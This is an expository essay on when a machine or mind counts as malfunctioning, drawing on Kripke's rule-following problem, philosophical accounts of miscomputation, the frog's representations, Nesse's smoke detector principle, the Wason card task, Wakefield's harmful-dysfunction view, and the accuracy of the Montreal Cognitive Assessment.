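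Inspecting a machine's circuits is better than watching its outputs, because it reveals what the machine would do as well as what it has done. However, a circuit can lack a part it is supposed to have. The Pentium's division table, for example, lacked five entries it needed. If the chip had been meant to compute the function it did compute, it would have worked perfectly, and filling in those entries would have made it defective. Someone who read the table under a microscope could have predicted every wrong quotient, but the quotients were wrong only because Intel had built the chip to divide.

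In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler (1987) defends the standard account of what it is for a physical system to compute a function. He argues that "a very minor and natural elaboration" of it answers Kripke without circularity. Any such elaboration has to specify which circumstances are normal for the machine without mentioning the function it is supposed to compute.

One could propose, for example, that a machine multiplies if it would always give the product when supplied with more memory, as long as its parts kept behaving as they do now. This handles limited memory well, because a machine that multiplies correctly until it runs out of storage would continue to do so with more, so it is a multiplier and not a nultiplier. The proposal handles breakdowns less well. If a gear slips once in every million turns, slipping is part of how it behaves now. To exclude the slips, one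 has to say that the gear is supposed to turn one notch each time, which its behaviour does not show.

Counting only what each part does most of the time might help, but it would not exclude consistent faults. The faulty processor core at Facebook, for example, gave the wrong answer every time for certain numbers. Even so, the proposal is progress because it reduces the question of what a whole machine should do to many smaller questions about its parts, which have fewer plausible answers. Answering them still requires some information from outside the machine.

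### Whether selection history can decide

Natural selection might determine what a brain is meant to compute, as designers do for a computer. Ruth Millikan, whose definition of function requires a thing's past effects to help explain why it exists, answered Kripke this way in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990). Her example is the male hoverfly, which turns to intercept passing females. The direction of its turn depends on how the female's image moves across its eye. Past hoverflies made only a finite number of these turns, so the turns fit many rules, including one that matches the usual rule except at an image speed no hoverfly has ever encountered.

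Millikan holds that the fly is supposed to follow the usual rule because conforming to it explains how earlier flies caught females and left offspring. The exception plays no part in that explanation. On this view, a fly that turned the wrong way would break a rule set by its ancestors' history, and a biologist could say so without first deciding which of the fly's own turns to disregard.

Feser reports Buechner's objection that, for any program natural selection might have given us, another would have had equal survival value. This is plainly true of two rules that agree on every case any ancestor encountered, since they produce the same behaviour and the same number of offspring. Selection can favour a heart for pumping blood rather than for making a sound, but it cannot favour one of these rules over the other.

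Millikan's answer therefore has to rely on more than survival value. Suppose someone claims that the heart's function is to pump blood until 2100 and then stop. Every heart so far has behaved as this claim requires, but a biologist explaining why animals have hearts would mention the pumping and not the date, which adds nothing to the explanation. This is a good reason to reject the claim. A determined sceptic could reply that the explanation covers only past pumping and implies nothing about what hearts should do in 2101. To answer him, one has to say that pumping before and after 2100 is a single kind of activity, while pumping until 2100 and then stopping is not. Selection history does not establish this, though nearly everyone accepts it.

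Multiplication is a harder case than the heart. People started doing long multiplication too recently for natural selection to have shaped a mechanism for it. Selection may have favoured a general ability to learn rules from other people. The ability to multiply would then have only a derived function, which is to follow whatever rule the teacher taught. But the teacher has also worked through only a limited number of examples, so one still has to ask which rule she meant.

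When a capacity has limits, a more practical doubt is whether those limits are failures or part of its function. Imagine an animal that judges the size of a rival group exactly up to four and only roughly beyond that. Its brain may have the function of counting exactly, and fail to do so with larger groups. Or selection may have favoured exact judgements of small groups and rough, less demanding ones of large groups, in which case the rough judgements are what the brain is supposed to produce. Here the two descriptions imply different histories, so evidence could in principle decide between them. It would have to show what benefits and disadvantages precise judgements of large groups would have had for the animal's ancestors.

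Feser, an Aristotelian, instead thinks that purposes built into nature could settle which program a brain is following, though accepting them would mean giving up the materialist view of matter. Buechner is unsympathetic to this suggestion.

### Natural and unnatural functions

Burgess describes another reply, which he attributes to followers of the philosopher David Lewis: the world has real divisions independent of human interests, and some functions follow these divisions better than others. On this view, multiplication is more natural than nultiplication, and a calculator whose answers fit both is computing the more natural one. Burgess compares this to cutting a diamond. The cutter taps only a small part of the surface, and not very accurately, but the crystal splits along one of its own planes.

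Kripke had considered a related idea, that a person means multiplication because it is the simplest function that roughly fits his answers. He objected that nobody had worked out how to measure simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting. The appeal to naturalness is meant to avoid this objection, because natural divisions are supposed to exist whether or not anyone can measure them. Burgess says he can respond to this only with an "incredulous stare".

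Even if natural functions exist, they are not enough to settle what the till is supposed to do. Charging for every tin is a more natural rule than charging for every tin but the tenth, so if naturalness decided the matter, a shop that programmed the discount would have a malfunctioning till. Two tills could also have the same circuits and give the same receipts, one because the shop wanted the discount and the other because a programmer made a mistake. Naturalness cannot distinguish the working till from the faulty one. It is more useful for ruling out rules that nobody would think of following, like the heart's retirement in 2100, and Millikan's account seems to need some help of this kind. But when two rules are both reasonable, one has to find out what the makers wanted or what selection favoured.

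### What counts as a miscomputation

Philosophers of computing face a similar problem when they ask how a computer can compute wrongly. A computing system miscomputes when it produces a result it should not have produced. Piccinini (2015), in *The Importance of Miscomputation*, gives the Pentium's division error as an example and argues that any adequate account of computing must explain how such errors are possible.

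He thinks two older accounts cannot explain miscomputation. According to the mapping account, a physical system computes a function if its states can be matched up with the steps of a computation. Whatever a system does, its states will match the steps of some computation, so on this account it never computes wrongly. The semantic account, which says that computing means manipulating representations, cannot explain miscomputation as misrepresentation, because the two don't always occur together. A till can correctly add up prices that are wrong, and a faulty till can make a mistake that happens to cancel out a wrong price and give the right total.

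Piccinini prefers a mechanistic account, on which a computer is a mechanism whose function is to transform strings of digits according to a rule. Since it has a function, it can fail to perform it. He allows for five kinds of miscomputation, which Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, lists before rejecting them all. The till can illustrate each of them:

| Source of the mistake | Example |
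|---|---|
| The design does not achieve what the designer intended | The designer chooses a circuit that cannot handle discounts |
| The manufacturer departs from the design | The factory leaves out a wire that the drawing shows |
| A part stops working as built | A wire comes loose after a year |
| The program is wrong | The programmer makes the ninth tin free instead of the tenth |
| The user makes a mistake | The cashier scans the same tin twice |

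In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) base their taxonomy of miscomputation on the levels at which engineers describe a computer, from its specification down to its hardware. They distinguish errors of functioning, such as a loose wire, from errors of design, such as a badly chosen circuit. They count both as miscomputations, and conclude that malfunction, as philosophers of artefacts usually understand it, is only one type of miscomputation.

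Dewhurst (2014), in *Mechanistic miscomputation*, replied that errors of design should not count as miscomputation. If a programmer makes the wrong tin free, a till with sound hardware still carries out her instructions correctly. He also treats the missing wire as the factory's mistake. This is less convincing, because a till with a missing wire has a fault that correctly built tills lack, whoever is to blame.

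By 2020 Dewhurst had concluded that errors of functioning are not miscomputations either. If a computer catches fire, it is no longer computing, so it isn't miscomputing. The harder case is a part that keeps computing after it has changed, such as an AND gate that becomes too sensitive to voltage and now behaves as an OR gate. Dewhurst agrees that the gate has malfunctioned. But on his view, to compute is just to follow the rule embodied in a system's physical structure, and the gate perfectly follows the rule its structure now embodies, which is the rule for OR. The original rule existed only in the designer's plans, to which the gate has no access.

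Dewhurst's conclusion follows if the only rule that matters is the one embodied in the machine. This makes the machine its own standard, which Dewhurst can accept because he still uses the designer's standard to decide whether the part has malfunctioned. His disagreement with Piccinini is then mostly about whether to call the resulting wrong answers computational errors. He doesn't object to people using the word "miscomputation" informally, but he has a practical reason for avoiding it. A programming mistake and a loose wire need different repairs, and using one word for both may hide the difference. This is sensible advice, but miscomputation could still be a real category, just as illness is one even though different illnesses need very different treatments.

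### What a system computes and what it should compute

*How to Explain Miscomputation* (Tucker 2018) accepts much of this view but holds that systems can still miscompute. Tucker compares a system that miscomputes to a child who throws his broccoli across the room when he should be eating it. We can describe what the child is doing without mentioning what he should be doing, and then compare the two. Tucker holds that what a system computes depends only on its internal organisation, while what it should compute depends on something outside it, such as its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history. A system miscomputes when what it computes differs from what it should compute. On this account, Dewhurst's gate miscomputes because it is computing OR when it should be computing AND.

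Tucker criticises Piccinini, and also Fresco and Primiero, for treating every malfunction of a computing mechanism as a miscomputation. Imagine three devices that should give a low voltage when both inputs are low. The first does so, the second gives nine volts, and the third gives no output. Tucker says that the third has malfunctioned but has not miscomputed, because it has not computed anything. The same is true of a device whose output is stuck at two volts. Its output is correct whenever it should be a low voltage, but it does not depend on the inputs.

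In another of Tucker's examples, a device is supposed to treat three volts or less as 0 and more than five volts as 1, and to output 0 when both inputs are 1. A damaged copy treats everything up to six volts as 0. When both its inputs are six volts, it outputs three volts. Under the intended reading, this is the correct output, 0, for inputs of 1 and 1. But the damaged device does not distinguish six volts from three, so Tucker describes it as having received 0 and 0. A tester who tried only this case would pass the damaged device. Setting both inputs to three volts would expose the damage if a sound device is supposed to output 1 in that case, because the damaged one would output three volts again.

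Tucker admits that, on his account, a solar system may count as computing something, since its internal organisation is enough. Piccinini's account avoids this because a solar system has no function. For readers who object to counting solar systems, Tucker suggests a compromise in which a system computes only if computing is one of its functions, but its internal organisation alone determines what it is computing at a given moment.

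Tucker's account doesn't remove Kripke's problem entirely. For simplicity, Tucker assumes that a system always behaves as its organisation disposes it to, but Kripke's gears sometimes slip. If a processor core gives a wrong product once in seven weeks, one can say either that it computes multiplication and occasionally fails, or that it computes something slightly different and never fails. Tucker's separation works best for lasting changes, such as the altered gate, because the new pattern is stable enough for an engineer to identify without knowing what the designer intended.

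Fresco and Shagrir (2026), in *The Challenge of Miscomputation*, pose a dilemma for accounts on which to compute is to meet a norm. If the norm for a till is to compute one particular function, such as the price with the discount, then a till that computes anything else fails to meet the norm. On these accounts it isn't computing, so it can't be miscomputing. If the norm is only to compute some function, the till meets it whatever it charges, so it is computing but not miscomputing.

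The dilemma is a difficulty for any account that uses one norm for both jobs. Comparing computing to the heart's pumping does not remove it. A heart keeps the function of pumping even when it cannot pump, but a heart that has stopped is failing to pump, not pumping badly. A weak heart does pump badly, and doctors can say so because they can recognise pumping without first deciding how much blood the heart should move. An account of miscomputation likewise needs a way to recognise what a system is computing that does not depend on its computing the right thing. Tucker's compromise provides one by using the general norm to decide whether a till is computing, its circuits to decide what it is computing, and the particular norm to decide whether the price is right. This avoids the dilemma, but it means that computing no longer consists only in meeting a norm.

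Tucker applies the same distinction to brains. Suppose part of an animal's brain has to compute one function to help the animal survive, but a lesion causes it to compute another. Tucker would call this a miscomputation. A neuroscientist could discover the second function by recording how the damaged tissue responds to different inputs. Recordings from healthy animals would show what that part of the brain usually computes, but to know that it is supposed to compute that function, she would also need to know what computing it did for the animal's ancestors.

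## When a mind's error is a malfunction

A person can give a wrong answer without any malfunction in their mind. Someone who glimpses a sheet of crumpled paper blowing along a street may take it for a cat even though their eyes and brain are working normally. A broken mechanism can also be right by luck, as a stopped clock is twice a day. Counting a person's mistakes therefore doesn't show which of them, if any, come from a malfunction. To find that out, a tester needs to know what the person's mental mechanisms are supposed to do, and philosophers disagree about this even in simple cases such as a frog catching flies.

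### The frog and the pellet

A frog flicks its tongue at almost any small, dark thing that moves past its eyes. In a pond, many of these things are flies, but the frog will also snap at a small dark pellet that an experimenter rolls past it. Whether the frog has made a mistake depends on what the brain state that causes the snap represents. The woman in the street who took paper for a cat was in a state that represents cats, so her state misrepresented the paper.

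Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses the frog's state, its prey-catching system. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she asks what had to be in front of earlier frogs when this system helped them survive. It had to be food, so the state represents frog food. A frog that snaps at a pellet is therefore misrepresenting the pellet as food, though nothing is wrong with the frog.

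Karen Neander looks instead at the visual system that produces the state. Selection can favour a system for responding to something only if the system can respond to it, and a frog's eyes can detect that a thing is small, dark and moving, but not whether it is nutritious. On her view, the state represents something small, dark and moving, so the frog has seen the pellet correctly even though the pellet isn't food. Her account still allows for error. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs, because the malfunction makes it misrepresent them.

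Jerry Fodor thought that selection could not decide between such descriptions. If flies and small, dark, moving things always went together in the ancestral pond, snapping at one was just as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that hearts are for pumping and not for thumping, although the two always go together. This doesn't settle the matter for the frog, because detecting small, dark, moving things and swallowing food both helped its ancestors to survive. Nicholas Agar combines the two descriptions, so that the frog's state represents small, dark, moving food. Daniel Dennett and David Papineau accept that in so simple an animal there may be no fact about which description is right, in which case there would also be no fact about whether the frog was wrong about the pellet.

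Both main accounts have problems. Critics say that Millikan's method attributes to the frog the absurdly detailed thought that there is uninfected food here and no crow, because flies fed the frog's ancestors safely only when the flies were healthy and no crow was nearby. Neander's method avoids this problem and fits the way scientists explain vision, which begins with the visible features of things. But it applies only to perception, so it doesn't explain how animals come to represent what they cannot see, such as whether a thing is good to eat.

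None of these philosophers has to conclude that the healthy frog is malfunctioning. Even on Neander's account, a healthy system can misrepresent. A grey patch on a green background may look reddish to people with perfect colour vision. Someone with red-green colour blindness may also see red where there is none, but because something is wrong with his visual system. A tester who heard only a single report of "red" could not tell which of the two had happened.

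### Why a healthy alarm is usually false

The frog's mistake, if it is one, does little harm and is presumably rare, but some healthy mechanisms are wrong nearly every time they act. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, the psychiatrist Nesse explains why, using the example of an impala that hears a noise from behind a bush. The noise is too loud for a mouse but might not be a lion. Running away uses some energy, c, whether or not a lion is there. Staying does the impala no harm if there is no lion, but if there is one, the impala suffers a much greater loss, L.

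| | Lion | No lion |
|---|---|---|
| Run | c | c |
| Stay | L | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the noise came from a lion, c the energy the impala uses by running, and L the loss from an attack, measured in the same units. Staying means an average loss of pL, so the impala does better to run whenever c is less than pL, which means whenever p is greater than c/L. Nesse supposes that running uses 300 kilocalories and that an attack is equivalent to losing 300,000. The threshold is then 300/300,000, or one in 1,000. If the impala runs from 1,000 noises at this threshold, on average one will have come from a lion and 999 from harmless animals.

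At the threshold, the impala loses the same number of kilocalories by running as by staying. Suppose a noise is twice as likely to come from a lion, with a probability of one in 500. Over 1,000 such noises, the impala loses 300,000 kilocalories if it always runs and 600,000 if it always stays, because two of the noises come from lions. Running halves its losses, even though 998 of the 1,000 alarms are false.

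Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people put up with an alarm that goes off when they burn toast so that it will also go off in a fire. He applies it to pain, vomiting, coughing and panic. If the impala runs whenever the chance of a lion is at least one in 100, fewer than 99 per cent of its alarms will be false, because it also runs from noises that are much more likely to be lions. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse 2018) gives the figure as 99 per cent, which is true only of responses at the threshold.

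A mechanism can therefore do what it is supposed to do and still be unreliable, in the sense that it is often wrong about whether there is a lion. An impala that ran only when a lion was more likely than not would be right far more often, but it would soon be killed. Marks and Nesse (1994) accordingly suggest in *Fear and Fitness* that there may be a disorder of too little anxiety. As with the frog, it is not clear that the false alarms are misrepresentations. The impala's fear is usually false if it represents a lion, but it may be right every time if it represents a risk worth running from.

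The best threshold for running from a noise also depends on how common lions are. If lions make one in 1,000 of the rustles in a valley, an impala should run from any rustle that is even slightly more typical of a lion than of a harmless animal. If they make one in 10,000 in another valley, it should run only when a rustle is about ten times as typical of a lion as of a harmless animal. An impala with the right threshold for the first valley would run too often in the second, even if its ears and brain worked perfectly.

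Nesse's calculation describes the best possible mechanism, assuming that running always works and that selection has come close to the best. It doesn't show that any particular panic attack is normal, because an alarm can also break, and a broken alarm may behave just like a sensitive one. To tell them apart, a tester would need to know how often the alarm goes off in different circumstances, how common the danger was for the animal's ancestors, and how much each kind of mistake harmed them.

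### Four cards

Human reasoning is harder to judge, because people disagree about both what the right answer would show and what the mechanism is for. The standard example is a task that the British psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. The experimenter lays out four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show a D, another letter, a 3 and a 7. The participant has to pick only the cards she would need to turn over to find out whether this rule is true of the four: if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other.

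The correct choice is the D and the 7, since a D with a 7 on the back would break the rule, whichever side faces up. The 3 is irrelevant, because the rule permits any letter behind it. Most people choose the D alone, or the D and the 3.

Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017) combined 228 experiments in *The Wason Selection Task*. With abstract rules like this one, 19 per cent of the choices they counted were correct. The figure was 29 per cent for rules about everyday matters, such as places and how to travel there, and 64 per cent for social rules about what people may or must do. For example, when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, most participants see that they should check the beer drinker and the person who is under age. All three figures overstate the success rate because they count only the four patterns of choice that most studies report. In one experiment with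 an abstract rule, only 20 of 351 people chose correctly, which is under 6 per cent.

Researchers disagree about why the social version is so much easier. Leda Cosmides thinks that people have a mechanism for detecting cheats, meaning anyone who takes a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. Fiddick (2003) points out in *Is There a Faculty of Deontic Reasoning?* that participants would then be choosing the logically correct cards by accident. *A cheater-detection module?* counts this among the "dubious interpretations" of the task. The two versions also differ in a simpler way, because people have to find out whether the abstract rule is true, whereas they accept the beer rule and look for someone breaking it. Success with the beer rule is therefore weak evidence of a working capacity for abstract logic, and failure with the letters and numbers is weak evidence of a malfunction.

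### What the wrong card shows

The philosopher Cohen (2012), in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, a paper that first appeared in 1981, held that no experiment could show ordinary people to be irrational. He relied on a distinction from linguistics between competence, the rules a person has mastered, and performance, what she does with them on a given occasion. Someone who has mastered long multiplication will still go wrong if she tries to multiply two ten-digit numbers in her head. Cohen's argument runs roughly as follows:

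1. The only way to find out how people ought to reason is to start from their considered intuitions about particular inferences and work these into a system.
2. The way to find out what competence people have is to start from the same intuitions.
3. The two results must therefore agree, and ordinary people's competence cannot fall short of the standard.
4. Wrong choices of cards must come from something else, such as an unfamiliar task that misleads people who have mastered the relevant rule.

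Cohen's standard is thus what ordinary people would accept on reflection. Some evidence supports him. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) reports that participants who repeat the task with feedback start looking for cards that could break the rule. They seem able to understand this once someone points it out. But the mistakes people make are less scattered than one would expect from tiredness or lapses of attention. Ragni and colleagues compared each experiment with 10,000 simulated ones in which people picked each card independently, and found that the real choices were more regular. Cohen could answer that limits on performance can be regular too, as they are in mental arithmetic. But then he faces Saul Kripke's problem about calculators. One must already know what the competence is to attribute a wrong choice to performance.

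Stephen Stich rejects the first step of Cohen's argument because people can go on accepting a bad rule however long they reflect on it. Many gamblers believe that black is due after a run of reds, and Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett found a nineteenth-century logic textbook that defended the idea. If intuitions fixed the standard, these gamblers would be reasoning well. Stich therefore thinks that experiments could reveal a faulty competence. He also argues, much as Nesse does, that an animal quick to conclude it is in danger will often be wrong but may outlive more careful rivals, so natural selection does not guarantee a sound competence. In his later work he judges a way of reasoning by how well it helps people get what they value. By that standard, whether choosing the 3 is bad reasoning depends on what such habits do for people in other situations.

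Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who founded research on "heuristics and biases", used logic and probability theory as their standard. By this standard, choosing the D and the 3 is wrong, whatever anyone's intuitions. They thought that people rely on mental short cuts, or heuristics, which are generally useful but lead to predictable mistakes. They did not conclude that people's minds were broken, just as a healthy eye is subject to illusions.

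Gerd Gigerenzer objects to judging reasoning by logic regardless of what the problem is about. He judges a mental shortcut by how well it works in the situations where people use it. He and Klaus Hug gave people the rule that employees who work at the weekend get a day off during the week. Participants who took the employees' side tended to look for people who had worked at the weekend and got no day off, which is also the logically correct answer. Those who took the employer's side tended to look for people who had taken a day off without working at the weekend. That answer is logically incorrect, but it is what an employer who suspects cheating needs to know.

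There is a similar defence for choosing the card marked 3. A doctor who suspects that a rare berry causes a rash will learn more from people who have eaten the berry and people who have the rash than from checking what millions of people without a rash have eaten. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that participants treat the cards in this way. Ragni and colleagues set Oaksford and Chater's theory aside because it doesn't predict how often people make each choice. Looking at the 3 could still be a sensible habit, but it is not the correct answer to Wason's question, because there are only four cards and nothing about them is rare.

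Some of the quarrel comes from strong language. *Ending the Rationality Wars*, by Samuels, Stich and Bishop, quotes researchers who write of "bleak implications" and "inevitable illusions", and argues that the two camps disagree much less once such phrases are removed. Both camps accept that people often choose the wrong cards and that the same people reason well about other things. *Reason and Rationality*, by Samuels, Stich and Faucher (1999), separates the study of how people reason from the question of how they ought to, and Cohen, Stich and Gigerenzer disagree mostly about the second.

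None of these standards makes the usual mistake with the cards a malfunction. Nearly everyone makes it, including people with no sign of anything wrong. If Stich is right that competence can be faulty, the fault resembles the Pentium's design error, except that everyone agreed the Pentium was supposed to divide. The mistake would be a failure of proper function only if natural selection had favoured some mechanism for testing abstract rules, and nobody has shown that it did.

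### Wakefield's harmful dysfunction

Psychiatrists have to decide whether a patient has a disorder or is reacting normally to a hard life. In 1992 Jerome Wakefield proposed that a condition is a disorder if it harms the person, by the standards of her culture, and results from some mechanism inside her failing to perform the function that natural selection gave it. He calls this "harmful dysfunction".

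Wakefield counts a condition as a disorder only if a mechanism has failed and the failure causes harm. A man who cannot read because nobody taught him is worse off for it, but no mechanism in him has failed. A man with one failed kidney may never be harmed by it if the other works. Intense grief after a death is very painful, but on this view it is usually not a disorder, because people are probably built to grieve.

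Critics object that nobody knows what selection favoured in most mental mechanisms, so psychiatrists could hardly ever apply the definition. Wakefield answers that they can do without the history, just as William Harvey did when he identified the heart's function. They can infer from a patient's hallucinations that something has failed without being able to name the mechanism. He adds that where the history is unknown, psychiatrists should admit that they don't know whether the condition is a disorder. This defends the definition well, but it leaves doctors without an answer in many of the cases they argue about. Few people doubt that perception is for detecting what is there, but it is much less clear how long sadness is supposed to last or how still a child is supposed to sit. Christopher Boorse's standard, what is typical of people of the same age and sex, is easier to apply in such cases.

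Scott Lilienfeld and Lori Marino raised a different objection in 1995, arguing that some mental capacities are by-products of selection. Writing is only a few thousand years old, so natural selection can hardly have favoured a mechanism for reading, yet doctors recognise disorders of reading. Wakefield replies that reading depends on older mechanisms, such as those for telling shapes and sounds apart. If a child cannot learn to read because one of these has failed, she has a disorder. If they are all working and she still finds reading hard, she has no disorder, just as someone who is bad at chess has none. The reply is consistent, but it means a reading test alone can never establish the disorder.

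The most difficult cases are those in which a mechanism works as selection shaped it but its surroundings have changed. Nesse describes a reflex that releases insulin as soon as a person tastes something sweet, before any sugar has reached the blood. With an artificial sweetener no sugar follows, so the reflex lowers blood sugar for no purpose, though it has not malfunctioned. The same may be true of a person's fear response if it is suited to living among lions and she lives in a safe town. Critics say that if such a mismatch makes a person miserable enough, it is a disorder whatever her ancestors' circumstances were. Wakefield replies that it is a harmful condition but not a disorder, and that doctors may still treat it, as they treat the pain of childbirth.

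A drawback of this reply is that two people with equally disabling fear may differ in whether they have a disorder, and neither they nor their doctor may be able to tell. An advantage is that it draws attention to different remedies, since changing the surroundings might make more sense than repairing a mechanism that isn't broken. Mismatch and dysfunction can also occur together. *Darwinian medicine and mental disorders* (Nesse, 2006) lists new environments among six reasons why selection has left people vulnerable to disease, and a new environment may well damage a mechanism in addition to giving it misleading cues. In many species, stress early in life permanently lowers the threshold for later stress responses. This could be a useful adjustment to a dangerous world, but it can also end in illness.

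### Miscomputation in psychiatry

Some psychiatrists now look for disorders in the brain's computations, and they seldom consult the history of selection to decide which computations are wrong. In *(Mis)computation in Computational Psychiatry*, the philosopher Colombo examines a 2014 study of schizophrenia by Florian Schlagenhauf and colleagues. Patients and healthy volunteers in a brain scanner learnt by trial and error which choices brought rewards. The feedback was only partly reliable, and the good and bad choices sometimes swapped.

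Learning of this kind depends on prediction errors. If a person expects two coins and gets five, the error is plus three, and she should raise her expectation in proportion. The researchers fitted several mathematical models of learning to each person's choices. The healthy volunteers and some of the patients seemed to work out which choice was currently the good one. The other patients seemed to follow a simpler method, adjusting the value of each choice after each result. In the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, both groups of patients had weaker prediction-error signals than the volunteers. The researchers took the weak signal, not the simpler method, to be the malfunction.

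Colombo asks what makes the weak signal a miscomputation. On the mechanistic account, which Gualtiero Piccinini defends, it would have to be a malfunction, and the standard for malfunction would come from the history of selection or from the organism's goals of survival and reproduction. But the researchers never appealed to either, and Colombo notes that the selective history of the brain system is unknown or too uncertain to help. The signals weren't simply false either, since they were accurate given how much each patient expected and how much rewards mattered to him.

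Colombo concludes that the standard came from a specification the researchers supplied. They assumed that the signals represent errors in predicting reward, and used the mathematics of learning to work out how a system with such signals should perform the task. The patients' signals changed their expectations too little, so they learnt more slowly than they should have. Colombo therefore prefers a semantic account, in which both what a system computes and what it should compute depend on what its states represent.

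This convincingly describes how the researchers worked, but it is less clear that working this way makes the specification independent enough to show that something is broken. Researchers revise their view of what the signals represent when new recordings don't fit. Some now think that the same cells also signal surprises that have nothing to do with reward. An engineer who kept rewriting the specification to suit the chip would never find a faulty chip. The mathematics of learning gives some protection against this, because it doesn't change with the recordings, but it only determines how well a learner could do in a given task. Healthy people fall short of such standards all the time, as they do with Wason's cards. The patients stood out because they fell further short than the volunteers did.

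Doing better than healthy people is not a sure sign of health either. Most people are somewhat too optimistic about their own prospects, and Colombo mentions that patients with depression lack this bias. These patients might score higher on a test of how accurately people predict their own futures, but a psychiatrist would still count the missing optimism as a symptom.

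## How human cognition is tested

Doctors often have to decide whether a patient's memory or attention is failing, although nobody has a specification for how either should work. They usually compare the patient with other people. This comparison is useful, but it shows only that a patient differs from others, so the doctor has to find out separately whether anything is wrong.

### The Montreal Cognitive Assessment

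Suppose a woman of 75 tells her doctor that she keeps forgetting appointments. She may be ageing normally, or she may have mild cognitive impairment, a decline that leaves her able to live independently but often leads to dementia. The Montreal Cognitive Assessment is a one-page test for detecting this condition in about ten minutes. Nasreddine, Phillips and colleagues (2005), in *The Montreal Cognitive Assessment, MoCA*, divide its 30 points as follows:

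| Ability | Tasks | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Recall five words after about five minutes | 5 |
| Spatial ability | Draw a clock (3), copy a cube (1) | 4 |
| Planning and abstraction | Join numbers and letters in alternating order (1), list words beginning with a given letter (1), say what pairs of things have in common (2) | 4 |
| Attention | Repeat digits forwards (1) and backwards (1), tap at a target (1), keep subtracting seven (3) | 6 |
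| Language | Name a lion, a camel and a rhinoceros (3), repeat two complicated sentences (2) | 5 |
| Orientation | Give the date and place | 6 |

The doctor adds one point if the patient had 12 years of education or less, and counts a total of 26 or more as normal. If the woman left school at 16, recalls only one of the five words and loses a point on the clock, she gets 25 points plus one for her schooling, and just passes. Yet patients with mild impairment did worst at recalling the words.

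These numbers came from clinical experience and trials, not from a specification of how memory should work. Ziad Nasreddine chose the tasks from his experience of what such patients find difficult, and revised them over five years. He gave an early version to 46 patients and 46 healthy people, replaced five tasks that didn't separate the groups well, and gave more points to the tasks that separated them best. He and his colleagues then tried the final version on 94 people with mild impairment, 93 with mild Alzheimer's disease and 90 healthy volunteers. A cut-off of 26 gave the best balance between detecting the patients and passing the volunteers.

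A chip maker who worked this way would collect some chips that customers had returned and some that nobody had complained about, and keep whichever tests distinguished the two groups. This is sensible when there is no specification, but it depends on sorting the chips, or the people, correctly beforehand. In Montreal, specialists in memory clinics sorted people without using the new test. They relied partly on longer memory tests, and most patients with mild impairment scored at least 1.5 standard deviations below the average for their age and education on one or more of them. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7 per cent of people score that low on any one test, including some who have always done so. The specialists therefore also required at least six months of gradual memory loss, reported by the patient or the family.

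The point for education roughly corrects for the lower scores of people with less schooling. *Neuronal Biomarkers and Micronutrient Status in Adults with Mild Cognitive Impairment* describes it as a point for *less* than 12 years of schooling, so a patient with exactly 12 years and 25 points would fail under that rule but pass under the original. Other researchers vary the cut-off by level of schooling. *Synergistic Effects of Aldehyde Dehydrogenase 2 Polymorphisms and Alcohol Consumption* cites cut-offs for stroke patients under which someone with seven years of schooling fails with 24 points, while someone who cannot read passes with 14.

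### What a low score means

A test's sensitivity is the share of impaired people who fail it, and its specificity is the share of unimpaired people who pass. Nasreddine and his colleagues found that their new test had a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 87 per cent for mild impairment. The Mini-Mental State Examination, an older and widely used test, detected impairment in only 18 per cent of the same patients.

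These figures don't tell the woman how likely she is to be impaired if she fails. That also depends on how common impairment is among people like her. Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 10 per cent of them are impaired:

| | Impaired | Unimpaired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 90 | 117 | 207 |
| Pass | 10 | 783 | 793 |

Of the 207 people who fail, 90 (about 43 per cent) are impaired. Most of those who fail are unimpaired, because even a small share of the 900 unimpaired people is a large number. Nasreddine and colleagues report a much higher figure, 89 per cent (their rounded rates give 88), because about half of the people in that comparison were impaired. Similarly, the probability that a chip works, given that it passed its test, depends on the factory's yield.

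A pass is more informative here, since it lowers the chance of impairment from 10 per cent to just over 1 per cent. The test is therefore good for identifying who needs further examination, as its makers recommend, but it would be a poor basis for telling someone that she is ill.

Later studies often found lower accuracy. *Chinese-Language Montreal Cognitive Assessment for Cantonese or Mandarin Speakers* reports a sensitivity of 89 per cent and a specificity of 84 per cent in Korea, and 93 and 87 per cent in Japan, but only 83 and 50 per cent in a British study. With the British figures, if one person in ten had the condition, only 16 per cent of those who failed the test would be impaired. The original figures probably overstated the test's accuracy somewhat. The healthy volunteers had no complaints and had already scored normally on longer tests, which excluded many borderline people. The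 researchers also chose the cut-off using the same people on whom they measured its accuracy.

Many researchers now prefer a lower cut-off. *Automated MoCA scoring for Arabic speakers using hybrid AI* cites an analysis of 55 studies that recommended 24. According to *Effects of eight weeks of functional training with blood flow restriction*, the Persian version works best with 23. *Screening for Mild Cognitive Impairment in the Preoperative Setting* cites a study that counted only people with 21 points or fewer as impaired. A lower cut-off wrongly flags fewer healthy people but misses more people who are impaired. The best cut-off depends on how common impairment is and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

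### Whether a test measures what it claims to

One can check a bathroom scale against known weights, but there is no known quantity of working memory to check a test against. In their 1955 paper "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests", the American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that psychologists work out what else would be true if a test measured the intended ability, and then see whether it is.

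If a test measures working memory, for example, people should do worse on it when they have to keep something else in mind, and those who do well should find long sentences easier to follow. Scores should have little to do with eyesight. Each prediction that comes true supports both the test and the theory of working memory behind it. When a prediction fails, the test may measure something else, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Using a theory to check a test and the test to check the theory is somewhat circular, but many successful predictions would be hard to explain if both were wrong.

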